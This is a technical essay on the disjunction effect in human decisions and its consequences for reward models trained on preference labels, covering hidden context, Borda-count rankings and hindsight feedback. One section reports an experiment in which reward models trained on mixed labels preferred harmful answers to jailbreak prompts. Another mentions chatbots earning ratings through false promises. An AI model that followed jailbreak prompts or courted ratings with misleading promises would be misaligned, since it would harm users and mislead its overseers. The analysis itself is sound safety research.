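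x_A + x_notA − 1 ≤ x_U ≤ x_A + x_notA

For 69% and 57%, the lower limit is 26% and the upper limit is above 100%, so the observed 38% is well within the law's limits. The following group, built with the method in Gelastopoulos and Le Mens's proof, would produce exactly these percentages with no violators.

| Share of the group | After a win | After a loss | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38% | accept | accept | accept |
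| 31% | accept | refuse | refuse |
| 19% | refuse | accept | refuse |
| 12% | refuse | refuse | refuse |

Gelastopoulos and Le Mens prove that such a group exists for any three percentages that satisfy the law, so no stricter test is possible with group percentages alone. But a group can pass the test even if every member violates the principle. For example, if half the group answers yes, yes, no and the other half answers no, no, yes, all three percentages are 50%.

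We can tell which kind of group Tversky and Shafir had from the answers of the 98 people who saw all three versions, but not from the law. Their percentages, 69%, 59% and 36%, also satisfy the law, although 30 of the people violated the principle. The middle column of the table below shows how often each combination of answers occurred, according to Broekaert and colleagues.

| Win, loss, unknown | Observed | Expected from independent draws |
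|---|---|---|
| accept, accept, accept | 14% | 15% |
| accept, accept, refuse | 27% | 26% |
| accept, refuse, accept | 11% | 10% |
| accept, refuse, refuse | 17% | 18% |
| refuse, accept, accept | 6% | 7% |
| refuse, accept, refuse | 12% | 12% |
| refuse, refuse, accept | 4% | 5% |
| refuse, refuse, refuse | 8% | 8% |

The two harmless types, who accept after only one result and refuse otherwise, make up 29% of these people. But they explain little of the dip, because others who accept after only one result also accept in the unknown state and partly cancel them out. Summed across the rows, acceptance fell by about 34 percentage points between the win and unknown conditions, and people who violated the principle account for 23 of those points (27 minus 4). They also account for 23 of the 24 points between the loss and unknown conditions. Gelastopoulos and Le Mens's example proves that a dip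 can occur without violations, but violations account for most of the dip in the original experiment.

### Choices as random draws

This conclusion assumes that each answer shows a fixed preference. Broekaert and colleagues instead treat an answer as random, with odds that depend on the person's tendency to accept in that condition, so in their view it is a mistake to count violators.

The original data fit this view closely. The last column of the table shows the shares expected if all 98 people had the same tendencies (69%, 59% and 36%) and each answer was an independent draw. For example, the expected share for accept, accept, refuse is 0.69 × 0.59 × 0.64, or 26%. In every row, the expected share is within about one percentage point of the observed share. The calculation also predicts 30 apparent violators, the same number observed. The individual answers thus contain almost no information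 beyond the three group percentages.

The dip still matters if everyone has the same tendencies, because everyone is then less likely to accept in the unknown state than in either known state. The Bradley-Terry model, which also treats each choice as a random draw, converts the acceptance rates of 69% and 59% in the known states and 36% in the unknown state into score differences of about 0.80, 0.36 and −0.58. The third is not a weighted average of the first two, so the expected-utility formula fails for tendencies too.

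The two defenses of people's rationality conflict. If each person's preferences are fixed, the dip could be harmless, but the 30 individuals violate expected utility. If choices are instead random draws from shared tendencies, those individuals' choices are not evidence of a violation, but the dip departs from expected utility.

A mixture of people with different probabilities of accepting might avoid both problems. Suppose each person's probability of accepting in the unknown state lies between their probabilities in the two known states. Such a person would accept in both known states and refuse in the unknown state at most 25% of the time. They would reach that maximum only if they always accepted in one known state and accepted half the time in the other two conditions. The observed rate was 26 out of 98, just above the maximum. If everyone were at the maximum, the acceptance rates in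 the two known states would add up to 150%, but the observed rates add up to 128%. Such a mixture therefore seems a poor fit, though a sample of 98 is too small to rule it out.

The prisoner's dilemma gives stronger evidence against both defences. According to Pothos and Busemeyer, players in Shafir and Tversky's experiment cooperated in 3% of choices when they knew the opponent had competed, 16% when they knew the opponent had cooperated, and 37% when they did not know the opponent's move. Under the disjunction law, the last figure could be at most 3% + 16% = 19%. Apart from sampling error, at least 18% of the choices must therefore come from players who would compete against either known move but cooperate against an unknown one.

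Random choice doesn't explain this result, because the law also holds for people who choose at random, as long as their probability of cooperating when they don't know the opponent's move lies between their probabilities for the two known moves. A probability between two others can't exceed their sum, and the same holds for group averages. Even if players cooperated in the hope that the opponent was thinking the same way, their choice had no causal effect on the opponent's move, so Pearl's version of the sure-thing principle still applies.

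### Adding an interference term

Quantum models of choice keep the equation that mixes the two conditions and add a term to make it balance. They use the probability rules of quantum theory and make no claim about the physics of the brain. For the 98 people who answered all three versions, the average acceptance rate in the known states is ½ · 0.69 + ½ · 0.59 = 0.64. The rate in the unknown state was 0.36, so

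0.36 = 0.64 + δ, with δ = −0.28.

The number δ is the interference term. In ordinary probability, a person can reach "accept" through a win or through a loss, and the probabilities of the two routes add up. In quantum probability, each route has an amplitude, which can be a negative or complex number. The amplitudes are added first, and the probability is the squared size of the total. Here the routes on their own have probabilities ½ · 0.69 = 0.345 and ½ · 0.59 = 0.295. Combining them gives

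0.345 + 0.295 + 2 · √0.345 · √0.295 · cos θ ≈ 0.64 + 0.638 · cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the amplitudes. When θ is 90 degrees, the last part disappears and ordinary probability returns. Yukalov and Sornette calculate that the data require cos θ = −0.439, an angle of about 116 degrees. Supporters of these models compare this with two waves cancelling each other: the reason to play after a win and the reason to play after a loss combine to leave no reason at all.

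*What is Quantum in Probabilistic Explanations of the Sure Thing Principle Violation?* (Farhadi Mahalli and Pusuluk, 2023) traces the interference term, δ, to the player's initial prediction of the opponent's move. The model represents this prediction as a density matrix, a small table of numbers. Its diagonal holds ordinary probabilities, and its other entries, called coherence, have no counterpart in ordinary probability. If the initial coherence is zero, δ stays at zero however the player's thinking develops. A player who simply believes that the two moves are equally likely would therefore show no interference.

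They also object to the starting point of an earlier, influential quantum model by Pothos and Busemeyer. That starting point has maximum coherence. By the usual quantum measure, this leaves no uncertainty in the prediction, so it is an odd description of someone who doesn't know what the opponent will do. Half as much coherence gives 81% of the maximum uncertainty and still allows interference.

The obvious objection is that researchers calculate θ from the result they want to explain. Blutner and beim Graben use the same method for the holiday problem, where 54% would buy the trip if they had passed the exam, 57% if they had failed and 32% if they didn't know the result. They get an interference term of −0.23 and an angle of 114 degrees, and they acknowledge that fitting such parameters doesn't necessarily explain anything. For the gamble, some angle would fit any acceptance rate from 28%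 to almost 100% when the first outcome is unknown. No angle fits a lower rate, because refusals must follow the same formula.

Yukalov and Sornette agree that only fitting the interference terms to experiments "would have no scientific value", so they try to derive the terms' size in advance. Each term is twice a cosine multiplied by the square root of a product of four probabilities. With no other information, they assume that the cosine has an average size of ½ and that each probability is ½, which gives 2 · ½ · √(1/16) = ¼. They expect the term for taking action to be negative because people dislike uncertainty. The predicted acceptance rate for the original gamble is then 0.64 − 0.25 = 0.39, close to the observed 0.36. For the holiday problem, the predicted rate is about 0.31, compared with an observed 0.32.

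These are good matches, but both results were nearly twenty years old when Yukalov and Sornette published their rule. Other data on the gamble give a better test. The table uses the percentages from the previous section and assumes equal chances of winning and losing. The rule predicts a difference of −0.25 in every row.

| Experiment | Average of known states | Unknown state | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
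| Tversky and Shafir | 0.64 | 0.36 | −0.28 |
| Kühberger and colleagues | 0.59 | 0.43 | −0.16 |
| Lambdin and Burdsal | 0.55 | 0.38 | −0.17 |
| Broekaert and colleagues, random order | 0.56 | 0.60 | about +0.05 |
| Broekaert and colleagues, known states first | 0.67 | 0.67 | about 0 |
| Broekaert and colleagues, unknown state first | 0.61 | 0.70 | +0.09 |

The results of the two small replications have the predicted sign, but those of the three groups from Broekaert and colleagues are not close to the prediction, and two of them have the wrong sign. A rule that gives the same number for every experiment can't explain an effect that changes sign with the order of the questions.

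Pothos and Busemeyer give a different defence. They report that their model of the prisoner's dilemma predicted the sign and size of the interference term from the game's payoffs and a principle from social psychology. That would be better than choosing an angle afterwards. However, if the two known-state rates are x and y, and p is the weight on the first state, interference can raise the unknown-state rate to at most (√(p · x) + √((1 − p) · y))². This never exceeds x + y, whatever p is. For rates of 16% and 3% the ceiling is 19%, so interference of this form can't produce the 37% that Shafir and Tversky observed.

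This ceiling is the upper limit of the disjunction law, and applying the same reasoning to refusals gives the lower limit. So any three group percentages that the interference formula can fit could also come from a group in which everyone obeys the sure-thing principle. Group percentages alone therefore can't show that anyone's choices require a quantum model.

Question order effects provide better evidence for quantum models. The answers to two yes-or-no questions often depend on which one researchers ask first. The simplest quantum model predicts that the probability of answering yes to one question and no to the other will still be the same in both orders. Pothos and Busemeyer report that data from 70 national surveys in the United States agree well with this prediction, which doesn't depend on a fitted angle. This agreement supports the quantum account of question order, but it does little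 to explain why people would refuse a bet that they would accept after either result.

Broekaert and colleagues compared models on the gamble itself. In their classical model, a person is always in a definite state of mind and moves between states with certain probabilities. In their quantum model, no definite state exists until the person answers. The quantum model described all the main features of their data, including the order effect, and the classical one did not. They acknowledge that a different classical model might succeed, for example one that adds random noise between a person's state of mind and their answer.

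Tull and Ozawa (2026), in *Quantum-like Cognition in Process Theories*, prove that a classical model exists for essentially any data from questions asked one after another. The classical models that fail are those in which answering a question reveals a person's state of mind without changing it. If answering can also change that state, ordinary probability is enough to produce interference, even in a model whose rules involve no randomness. To rule out all classical models, researchers would need to study pairs of decisions made in parallel and find correlations too strong for any classical model, as physicists have done with particles. They could instead allow only models in which questions work as simple measurements, but quantum models of that kind can't explain answers that depend on the order of the questions yet stay the same when a question is repeated.

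A classical model of the gamble is easy to build by giving a person three states of mind, "I won", "I lost" and "I don't know", with acceptance probabilities of 0.69, 0.59 and 0.36. But it would fit any other three probabilities just as well, which is also the weakness of a utility that depends on what the person knows.

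## What a reward model can fit and where it goes wrong

A scalar reward model whose input includes what the annotator knew is as flexible as that three-state model and can match any three label frequencies. It goes wrong when developers limit this flexibility by leaving the annotator's knowledge out of the input, forcing one score to depend on others, or collecting labels in only some of the conditions.

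The acceptance rates of the 98 people in the original gamble can serve as hypothetical label frequencies. Suppose a user asks whether to play the game a second time, and response A advises playing while response B advises stopping. Then 69% of annotators prefer A when they know that the user won the first game, 59% when they know that the user lost, and 36% when they don't know. Nobody has collected such labels, and the later gamble experiments suggest that a real dip would usually be smaller or absent, so results calculated from these numbers are only illustrations. Unless stated otherwise, each condition has the same, very large number of labels.

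The table gives the share of annotators who prefer A, first in the labels and then as four different set-ups would predict it.

| Set-up | Won | Lost | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| The labels themselves | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.36 |
| Annotator's knowledge is in the prompt | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.36 |
| Annotator's knowledge is missing | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Unknown-state score must be the average of the other two | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
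| Labels from known states only, averaged afterwards | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.64 |

These results depend only on group frequencies, so they are the same whether individual annotators violate the sure-thing principle or the dip appears only at the population level.

### When the prompt includes what the annotator knew

Suppose the three prompts differ by one sentence: "I won the first game", "I lost the first game" or "I haven't heard how the first game went". The reward model can then fit the labels exactly by giving B a score of zero in all three prompts and giving A the score differences calculated earlier, 0.80, 0.36 and −0.58. Its average loss is 0.650, the lowest any model could reach when annotators disagree this much. Predicting 50% every time would give 0.693.

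Nothing in the training loss connects the three versions of the gambling question. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) proves that adding the same number to the scores of all responses to a prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy, even if the number differs between prompts. Each prompt therefore has its own zero point. The sure-thing principle is a claim about how the three differences relate to each other, and the Bradley-Terry model neither assumes nor enforces it.

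Comparisons between responses to different prompts would connect the prompts. Sun and colleagues found that reward models trained on these comparisons did better than those trained on the usual same-prompt comparisons, especially when the two responses to a single prompt were very alike. Such labels would fix the zero points, but they wouldn't rule out a disjunction effect, because three prompts with two responses each have six separate scores, which can produce three differences of any sign. The labels in this experiment came from another reward model, which has one score per response by construction. People might compare answers to different questions less consistently.

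The Bradley-Terry model restricts how responses to the same prompt relate to each other. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, give an example with three responses in which two-thirds of annotators prefer the first to the second, two-thirds prefer the second to the third, and two-thirds prefer the third to the first. To match each share, the model needs a score difference of log 2, or about 0.69, and the three differences would add up to 2.08. But the differences around a loop must add up to zero, because each score is added once and subtracted once, so no scores fit all three shares. The best fit scores all three responses equally and predicts 50% for every pair. This restriction applies only within a prompt, so a scalar reward can still represent any reversal between prompts.

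A real reward model is more constrained than the formula because one network with shared parameters scores every prompt. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) reviews a proof that if the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features of the text, training can rank one response above another even though every annotator prefers the other. The same weights have to fit all comparisons, so training may get a unanimous pair wrong in order to fit other pairs better. In the gambling example, a model trained on many users who knew their result and few who didn't might apply the first group's scores to the second.

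If the fit succeeds, the reward model misrepresents nobody in either of the two senses. It predicts the labels in all three states, and a policy trained on its scores will lean towards stopping when the result is unknown. The same applies to chat training whenever the user says what they know and don't know. But the labels themselves may not represent the annotators. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that labels range from reports of stable preferences to answers with no preference behind them, and that the field can't yet tell where on this range a given label falls. If the 36% came from people who hadn't thought the question through, the model has accurately learned their unconsidered answers.

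### When the annotator's knowledge is missing

Suppose the user only asks "Should I play again?", while some annotators know how the first game went. As in the cholesterol example, the model can learn only one score difference. The pooled share is (0.69 + 0.59 + 0.36) / 3, or about 0.547, which gives a difference of 0.19. The model therefore scores playing slightly higher in every condition. This matches the majority preference in both known states but not in the unknown one, where 64% of annotators preferred stopping.

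The average loss is 0.689, barely better than a coin flip. An ordinary check would not reveal the problem, because the model predicts that 54.7% of annotators will choose A for this input, and 54.7% do.

The direction of the error depends on the mix of labels. If a share q of them comes from annotators who don't know the result, and the rest is split evenly between wins and losses, then

pooled share preferring A = 0.64 − 0.28q.

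The predicted probability of playing again falls below 50% once q, the share of labels from the unknown state, exceeds 50%. When q is two-thirds, the score difference is −0.19 and the model scores stopping higher in every condition, which is right for the unknown state but wrong for both known states. The 50% threshold for q assumes that the known-state labels are split evenly between wins and losses. It would be 58% if they were all wins and 39% if they were all losses. No mix gets all three choices right, because the model ranks the options the same way in every condition.

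In chat training, a contractor who reads the same text as the reward model usually has no more information than the model. If this is true of all annotators, every label comes from the unknown state and the labels don't conflict. Conflicts arise when users label responses in their own conversations, because they know whether they won. They may also arise when a contractor assumes an outcome without noticing, for instance that someone who wants to play again must have won. Lambert similarly argues that low agreement between annotators may hide differences in context, which the reward model then averages over.

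Optimisation can magnify a reward difference as small as 0.19. For the training objective with penalty β, the best policy multiplies the starting model's odds of A against B by e^(d/β), where d is the reward difference. Suppose the starting model gives only these two responses, each half the time. With β = 1, the trained model advises playing 55% of the time, which matches the labels, but with β = 0.05 it does so 98% of the time, including to users who don't know their result. Halpern and colleagues also warn that optimisation can magnify small errors in a reward.

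Many developers replace disagreeing labels with a majority vote before training. If the vote covers all the labels for this input, a 54.7% majority becomes 100%, and minimizing the loss keeps increasing the reward difference between A and B until something else stops it. Taking a separate vote in each condition gives two votes for A and one for B, which corresponds to a reward difference of 0.69. Either way, voting makes the model more confident in A, which most annotators in the unknown condition reject.

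This set-up misrepresents annotators in the predictive sense, and a policy trained on the scores inherits the error.

### Hidden context and the Borda rule

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) provides the general theory of this problem. It uses the term "hidden context" for any information that affects a label but doesn't reach the reward model, such as facts that only the annotator can see, differences between annotators, mixtures of labelling instructions, and irrational or noisy judgement. A disjunction effect could enter the labels through the first or last of these. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) also counts situational factors as hidden context, along with annotator type and the labelling rubric.

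In the model of Siththaranjan and colleagues, a response a has a value u(a, z) that depends on the hidden context z, and the annotator picks the response with the higher value in that context. Here z can be what the annotator knows, which is "won", "lost" or "unknown". The reward model is trained on the choices without access to z. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by their Borda count, the average probability that a response beats another response, if there is unlimited data, every pair is compared equally often and the scores are unrestricted.

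Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. When the loss is at its minimum, no small change to a response's score can improve the fit, so each response's average predicted win rate must equal its average observed win rate. A higher score always means a higher average predicted win rate, so the scores must rank responses in the same order as the observed averages. With two responses, this equality directly gives the pooled 0.547. Halpern and colleagues trace the central equation to Ernst Zermelo, whose result Bradley and Terry later rediscovered.

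With more than two responses, the model's ranking of A and B also depends on what else the annotators compared. Suppose, for illustration, that a third response, C, explains the odds without giving advice, and that over all annotators A beats C half the time and B beats C 70% of the time. A's average win rate is then (0.547 + 0.50) / 2, or about 0.52, and B's is (0.453 + 0.70) / 2, or about 0.58. The reward model now ranks stopping above playing, although no annotator's opinion of either has changed and most who compared the two directly preferred playing.

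Hidden knowledge can also create the cycle that no scalar reward fits. Suppose annotators rank three responses A > B > C when they know the user won, B > C > A when they know the user lost, and C > A > B when they don't know. Each ranking is consistent, but pooling them in equal numbers produces the loop of two-thirds majorities that Dong and colleagues describe. A reward model trained on the pooled labels would score all three responses equally, whereas a model that was also given what the annotator knew could learn all three rankings.

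### How the Borda rule differs from expected utility

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a reward model that isn't given the context often fails to learn each response's average value across contexts. In one of their examples, a chatbot helps students apply to college, and users say whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose that 80% of users have high incomes and lose 1 unit of value by reading about it, while the other 20% gain 10 units. The average effect is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = +1.2, so including the information is better on average. But 80% of the labels favour leaving it out, so the reward model learns to give the response without it a higher score.

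This happens because a comparison records which response won, not by how much. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a response's Borda count equals its average percentile, which is the share of all responses it beats in each context, averaged over contexts. A response that is slightly better than all its rivals in some context gets the same credit there as one that is enormously better. This may be good when a few people have extreme and dangerous wishes, but it is bad for the students who need the grant.

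A small artificial experiment confirmed the theory. Each response had a number between 0 and 1, and a fair coin toss was the hidden context. Responses below 0.8 were worth their number. Those from 0.8 upwards were worth twice their number on heads and nothing on tails, so their average value also equaled their number. The response at 1 had the highest average value, but on tails it loses to every response below 0.8. Its average win rate is only 55%, the same as that of a response always worth 0.45. The learned scores closely followed the Borda counts, not the average values.

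The learned ranking does match the ranking by average value if the context adds independent, identically distributed noise to each response's value. What an annotator knows about the user will rarely act like such noise, because one fact can change the value of several responses together and in different directions. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method that learns only from comparisons can always recover the ranking by average value, so better training or more labels of the same kind would not solve the problem.

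### An experiment with two labelling instructions

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the idea on language using a public collection of preference labels from Anthropic. Annotators picked the more helpful and honest response for half the comparisons and the more harmless one for the other half. The input to a reward model trained on all the comparisons doesn't include which instruction the annotator followed, so the instruction is hidden context.

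They trained one reward model on each half and one on both. They then tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. Each jailbreak had a safe response and a harmful one, and they counted how often each model scored the harmful one higher. They also measured how often each model's scores matched annotators' judgments about which response to a harmless prompt was more helpful.

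A proposed remedy is a reward model that outputs a distribution over possible values for each response instead of one number. One version outputs a mean and a variance, and the other outputs a probability for each of several fixed values. Developers can then score a response by the distribution's mean or, more cautiously, by a value near its low end, which penalises responses whose value seems to depend on hidden context.

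| Reward model | Labels | Prefers harmful response | Agrees on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One number | Helpful only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| One number | Harmless only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| One number | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance, average | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Fixed values, average | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Fixed values, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

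The model trained on both kinds of label scored the harmful response higher on a quarter of the jailbreaks, against 3.7% for the model trained only on harmlessness. Outputting a range didn't help by itself, since the average score did slightly worse than the ordinary model in both versions. The cautious score did better, with little or no loss of helpfulness. The ranges also showed that the text of the responses didn't fully account for their value. In the mean-and-variance version, the text explained 89% of the variation in value for the helpful labels, 77% for the harmless ones and 53% for the mixture.

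This is good evidence that one number per response can blend two sets of labels into scores that suit neither. It is weaker evidence about the effects of annotators' knowledge, because the two instructions push preferences in opposite directions much more strongly than winning or losing a small bet does, and the experiment has no condition in which the annotator was uncertain. The remedy might also miss a disjunction effect. A mean difference of 0.12 with a combined spread of 1 predicts that about 55% of annotators prefer A, and so does a mean difference of 1.2 with a spread of 10. Labels on a single pair therefore can't distinguish annotators who are nearly indifferent from annotators who are sharply divided by what they know. The model has to infer this from comparisons with other responses, and even a correct inference would not identify the missing fact.

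### When the unknown-state score must be an average

Under expected utility, the score difference in the unknown state must be a weighted average of the differences in the known states. A developer could build this requirement into the reward model. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) defines the value of an ambiguous prompt as such an average.

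A reward model's form can also rule out a disjunction effect by accident. For example, a simple model might record the user's result as +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for unknown, and learn a score difference of the form a + b × result. The difference for an unknown result is then a, exactly halfway between a + b for a win and a − b for a loss. The model therefore cannot fit the effect, even though it has all the relevant information and enough labels.

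With equal weights on winning and losing, the best fit has to spread the error. Raising the known-state differences also raises the unknown-state one, so the fit improves until the pulls balance. At that point the predictions for the two known states are too low by the same amount k, and the prediction for the unknown state is too high by 2k. The value of k that makes the middle difference an average of the others is about 0.094:

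| | Won | Lost | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels preferring A | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.36 |
| Best fit | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Score difference | 0.39 | −0.01 | 0.19 |

All three predicted shares are wrong. The model predicts that most annotators prefer playing when the result is unknown, but most rejected it. After a loss, it predicts a nearly even split, but most preferred playing. Its average loss is 0.685, against 0.689 for the model without the state as an input. Adding what the annotator knew as an input barely improves the fit, because the model may not use that information in the way the labels require.

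The developer might let the model learn the weights too, treating them as the annotators' belief about the first game. The best fit then puts all the weight on a loss and predicts 0.69 after a win and 0.475 in both other states. The average log loss falls to 0.668, and the model gets the unknown-state choice right, but it now gets the choice after a loss wrong. It also implies that the annotators hold the absurd belief that a user who hasn't heard the result has certainly lost. As shown earlier, no weights can get all three choices right.

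This set-up again misrepresents annotators by failing to predict their labels. If a developer considers the unknown-state choices mistakes that the model should correct, leaving those labels out of the training data is more consistent than training on them and relying on the constraint. Here, including them lowers the score after a loss from a clear preference for playing to a tie, which distorts judgements that nobody disputes.

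### When labels come only from known outcomes

Suppose, then, that annotators judge the two options only after learning how the first game went. The reward model fits both sets of labels exactly, with differences of 0.80 and 0.36. The policy, however, has to act before anyone knows the result, and training makes it maximise the expected reward. If p is the probability of having won, the expected advantage of playing is

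0.80p + 0.36(1 − p),

which is positive for every p. At even odds it is 0.58, as if 64% of annotators preferred playing. When annotators really don't know the result, 64% of them prefer stopping.

This is the second kind of misrepresentation, in which every label is predictable but the policy still does what most annotators would refuse. Testing the reward model on labels like those in its training data can't reveal the problem, because nobody labelled the choice that the policy gets wrong.

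Ordinary chat training seldom works this way, since the annotator normally judges a response before its consequences appear. Training for agents that carry out tasks comes closer. The reward often arrives once it is clear whether the booking went through or the program ran, but the agent had to choose before knowing this. *RLHS* (2025) brings the same arrangement to chatbots that give advice. A simulated user acts on the advice, a model simulates the outcome, and the evaluator gives feedback after seeing it. The aim is to stop chatbots from earning good ratings with promises that later prove false, as they can under immediate feedback. That is a serious advantage, but if annotators behaved as in this illustration, moving from immediate to hindsight feedback would also switch the policy from stopping to playing.

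Lambert describes the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem as the theoretical justification for building reward functions. Under the theorem, a person whose choices among gambles are consistent in certain ways acts as if maximising the average of some utility function. The sizes of those utilities come from the choices among gambles. The reward model in this set-up has seen no such choices, so the theorem does not by itself justify averaging its scores. Its score of 0.80 reflects the fact that 69% of annotators agreed, not how much any of them cared.

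The difference can matter even when every annotator obeys the sure-thing principle. Suppose, as in the earlier group example, that one type of annotator gains 1 unit of utility from playing in the first state and loses 2 in the second, and another type has the reverse payoffs. Each type makes up 40% of annotators, and the remaining 20% gain 1 in either state. In each known state, 60% prefer playing, so both score differences are 0.41 and the policy plays. When the result is unknown and the odds are even, the first two types expect to lose half a unit, so 80% of annotators refuse and the average expected utility of playing is −0.2. The policy is therefore wrong by the annotators' own consistent values, whereas with a true disjunction effect it is wrong only if their choice in the unknown state deserves more weight than their choices in the known ones.

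Halpern and colleagues explain why this can't be detected from the labels. Two populations can produce the same choice frequencies but differ in which response gives them more utility on average, even when there are only two responses to compare. The labels don't record how strongly people feel, and a Bradley-Terry score can't recover that information.

A further problem arises when an agent's actions influence the outcome. In the gamble, the first game is already over, so each state has the same probability whether the policy plays or stops. Any number added to both scores in a state therefore cancels out. But suppose one action gives a task a 60% chance of success and another gives it 50%. If annotators have only compared actions within successful cases and within failed cases, a developer could add 5 to every score in the successful cases without changing any predicted label. That would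 raise the first action's expected reward by half a point relative to the second's, so the labels don't determine which action the policy should take.

Comparing whole attempts at the same task, including their outcomes, would determine how much a success is worth relative to a failure, but it would not remove hidden context. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) applies the Borda result to comparisons of whole action sequences, so an agent's reward model will also rank attempts by their average win rate if its input lacks information the annotators had.

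## How annotators' labels change with what they know

The label frequencies in the previous section come from gambling experiments, because nobody has published a direct test of preference labels for the disjunction effect. But researchers have measured some of its components. They have counted how often prompts leave out something that matters, compared labels from people who know more about the user with labels from people who know less, and checked whether people repeat their own judgements.

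### How often prompts leave something out

In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) sampled 3,580 queries from five datasets used to compare language models and had GPT-4o sort them by type. About 18% lacked information essential to an answer (e.g. "What is the best team in the league?"), 19% depended on opinion, 2% had several possible meanings, and 76% were open-ended. Some queries belonged to more than one type.

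Three language models then classified each query by whether it needed more context. All three classified 1,881 queries (53%) as needing it. For these, the models generated about nine follow-up questions per query, each with possible answers. One question for "Is coffee good for you?" was whether the user has hypertension. The 251 people who checked a sample judged about 76% of the questions important and about 90% of the answer sets realistic.

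Hypertension is a state in the sense used here, but many of the other follow-up questions ask about length, tone or format. The 53% figure therefore probably overstates how often a query leaves out a relevant fact. Still, most of the sample came from Chatbot Arena, where real users type their own prompts, and even the 18% of incomplete queries would account for many labels in a typical training set.

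### The same responses with and without context

Malaviya and colleagues next compared three pairs of language models in three settings. In the first, the models and the evaluators saw only the query. In the second, the models still saw only the query, but the evaluators also saw follow-up questions with one set of answers from the user. In the third, the models saw those answers too before responding. Three people judged each of 100 queries for every pair and setting, for a total of 2,700 human ratings. Five language models also judged each pair.

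The table gives the first model's winning margin, which is the percentage of queries it won minus the percentage it lost. If the margin changes sign, the winner has changed.

| First model against second | Evaluators | No context | Context for evaluators only | Context for models too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o against Gemini 1.5 Flash | People | −9 | −10 | +20 |
| | AI judges | −14 | +8 | +36 |
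| Claude 3.5 Sonnet against Llama 3.1 405B | People | +21 | +9 | +31 |
| | AI judges | +0.3 | −10 | +51 |
| Gemma 2 27B against Jamba 1.5 Large | People | −15 | −13 | +15 |
| | AI judges | +16 | −6 | +28 |

The first two settings use the same responses, so only the evaluator's knowledge changes between them. The AI judges changed their winner in all three pairs, although one had been a virtual tie. The human evaluators did not change theirs in any pair. Both human reversals came in the third setting, where the responses were new, so they may reflect how well each model used the context.

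The human results don't rule out an effect of context on people. Each human margin is based on at most 100 queries, so chance could move it by about 20 points in either direction. A margin can also stay steady while the labels on many individual queries change, if those changes cancel out.

Evaluators agreed more when they had context. Malaviya and colleagues measured agreement as the share of judgements that match the majority for that query, so two out of three counts as 67%. With the responses held fixed, human agreement rose from 71% to 75%, from 66% to 71% and from 71% to 74% in the three pairs, but none of these rises was statistically significant. The AI judges' agreement rose by 8 to 11 points, significantly in all three pairs. Three people who chose at random and answered "tie" a fifth of the time would score about 65% on this measure. Human agreement without context was therefore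 not far above chance, and a disjunction effect in a minority of annotators would be hard to detect in their labels.

The evaluators' written reasons are more suggestive. When evaluators had context, the share of reasons about surface features such as style, tone and length fell by 5 to 7 percentage points, and they wrote more about relevance and correctness. This resembles Tversky and Shafir's idea of missing reasons. An annotator who doesn't know whether the user has hypertension may choose the better-written answer about coffee, but might have chosen the other one on medical grounds if told that the user had hypertension, and also if told that the user didn't.

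This study comes closest to testing for disjunction effects in labels, because it holds the responses fixed and varies only what the evaluator knows. It also avoids a complication in the cholesterol example, where the user was waiting for the result too. In this study, the user knows about their hypertension in every setting, so the need to suit the advice to what the user knows can't justify a reversal.

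A test for a disjunction effect would need labels under every answer to the missing question. Malaviya and colleagues sampled only one set of answers per query, so nobody knows what the evaluators would have preferred under the others. They also assigned evaluators to settings at random, which rules out comparing the same person's labels with and without context. Finally, they pooled the results over queries.

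The disjunction law can't fill the gap. Suppose a query has n equally likely contexts and, averaged across them, a share m of annotators prefers response A once they know the context. By the same reasoning as for two states, at least 1 − n(1 − m) of annotators prefer A in every context, and by the disjunction law they should also prefer A without context. With two contexts and m = 54%, that is at least 8% of annotators. With three contexts and the same m, the bound is negative, so it rules out nothing. Nine questions with three answers each give almost 20,000 contexts.

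Researchers could adapt the study to test for a disjunction effect by keeping one follow-up question with two answers, such as the one about hypertension. The same people would judge the same two responses when given each answer and when given no answer.

### Beliefs about the system in training

The missing fact can also concern the system that the labels will train. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) asked annotators to compare videos of a simulated self-driving car. In each of 15 pairs, both drives were legal, but one saved time and left less room for error. Before labelling, one group watched the car drive well, a second watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw neither video. After attention checks and random removals to equalise the groups, 46 people remained in each.

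People who had seen the crash preferred the safer drives more than people who had seen good driving did (p = 0.015). The difference was modest. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one who had seen the crash would lean further towards safety about 65% of the time, ignoring ties. The analysis used only answers given with extreme confidence, so the difference in ordinary labels might be larger or smaller.

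This design resembles a disjunction test, since two groups received opposite information and a third received none. A population-level dip or rise would put the third group outside the range of the other two. Dandekar and colleagues report only that it didn't differ significantly from either, but their p-values imply that it was about 1.8 standard errors from the crash group and 1.1 from the good-driving group, and that those two were 2.8 apart. The first two distances add up to roughly the third, so the group without a video must have been between the other two, as the sure-thing principle would predict, with no sign of a dip.

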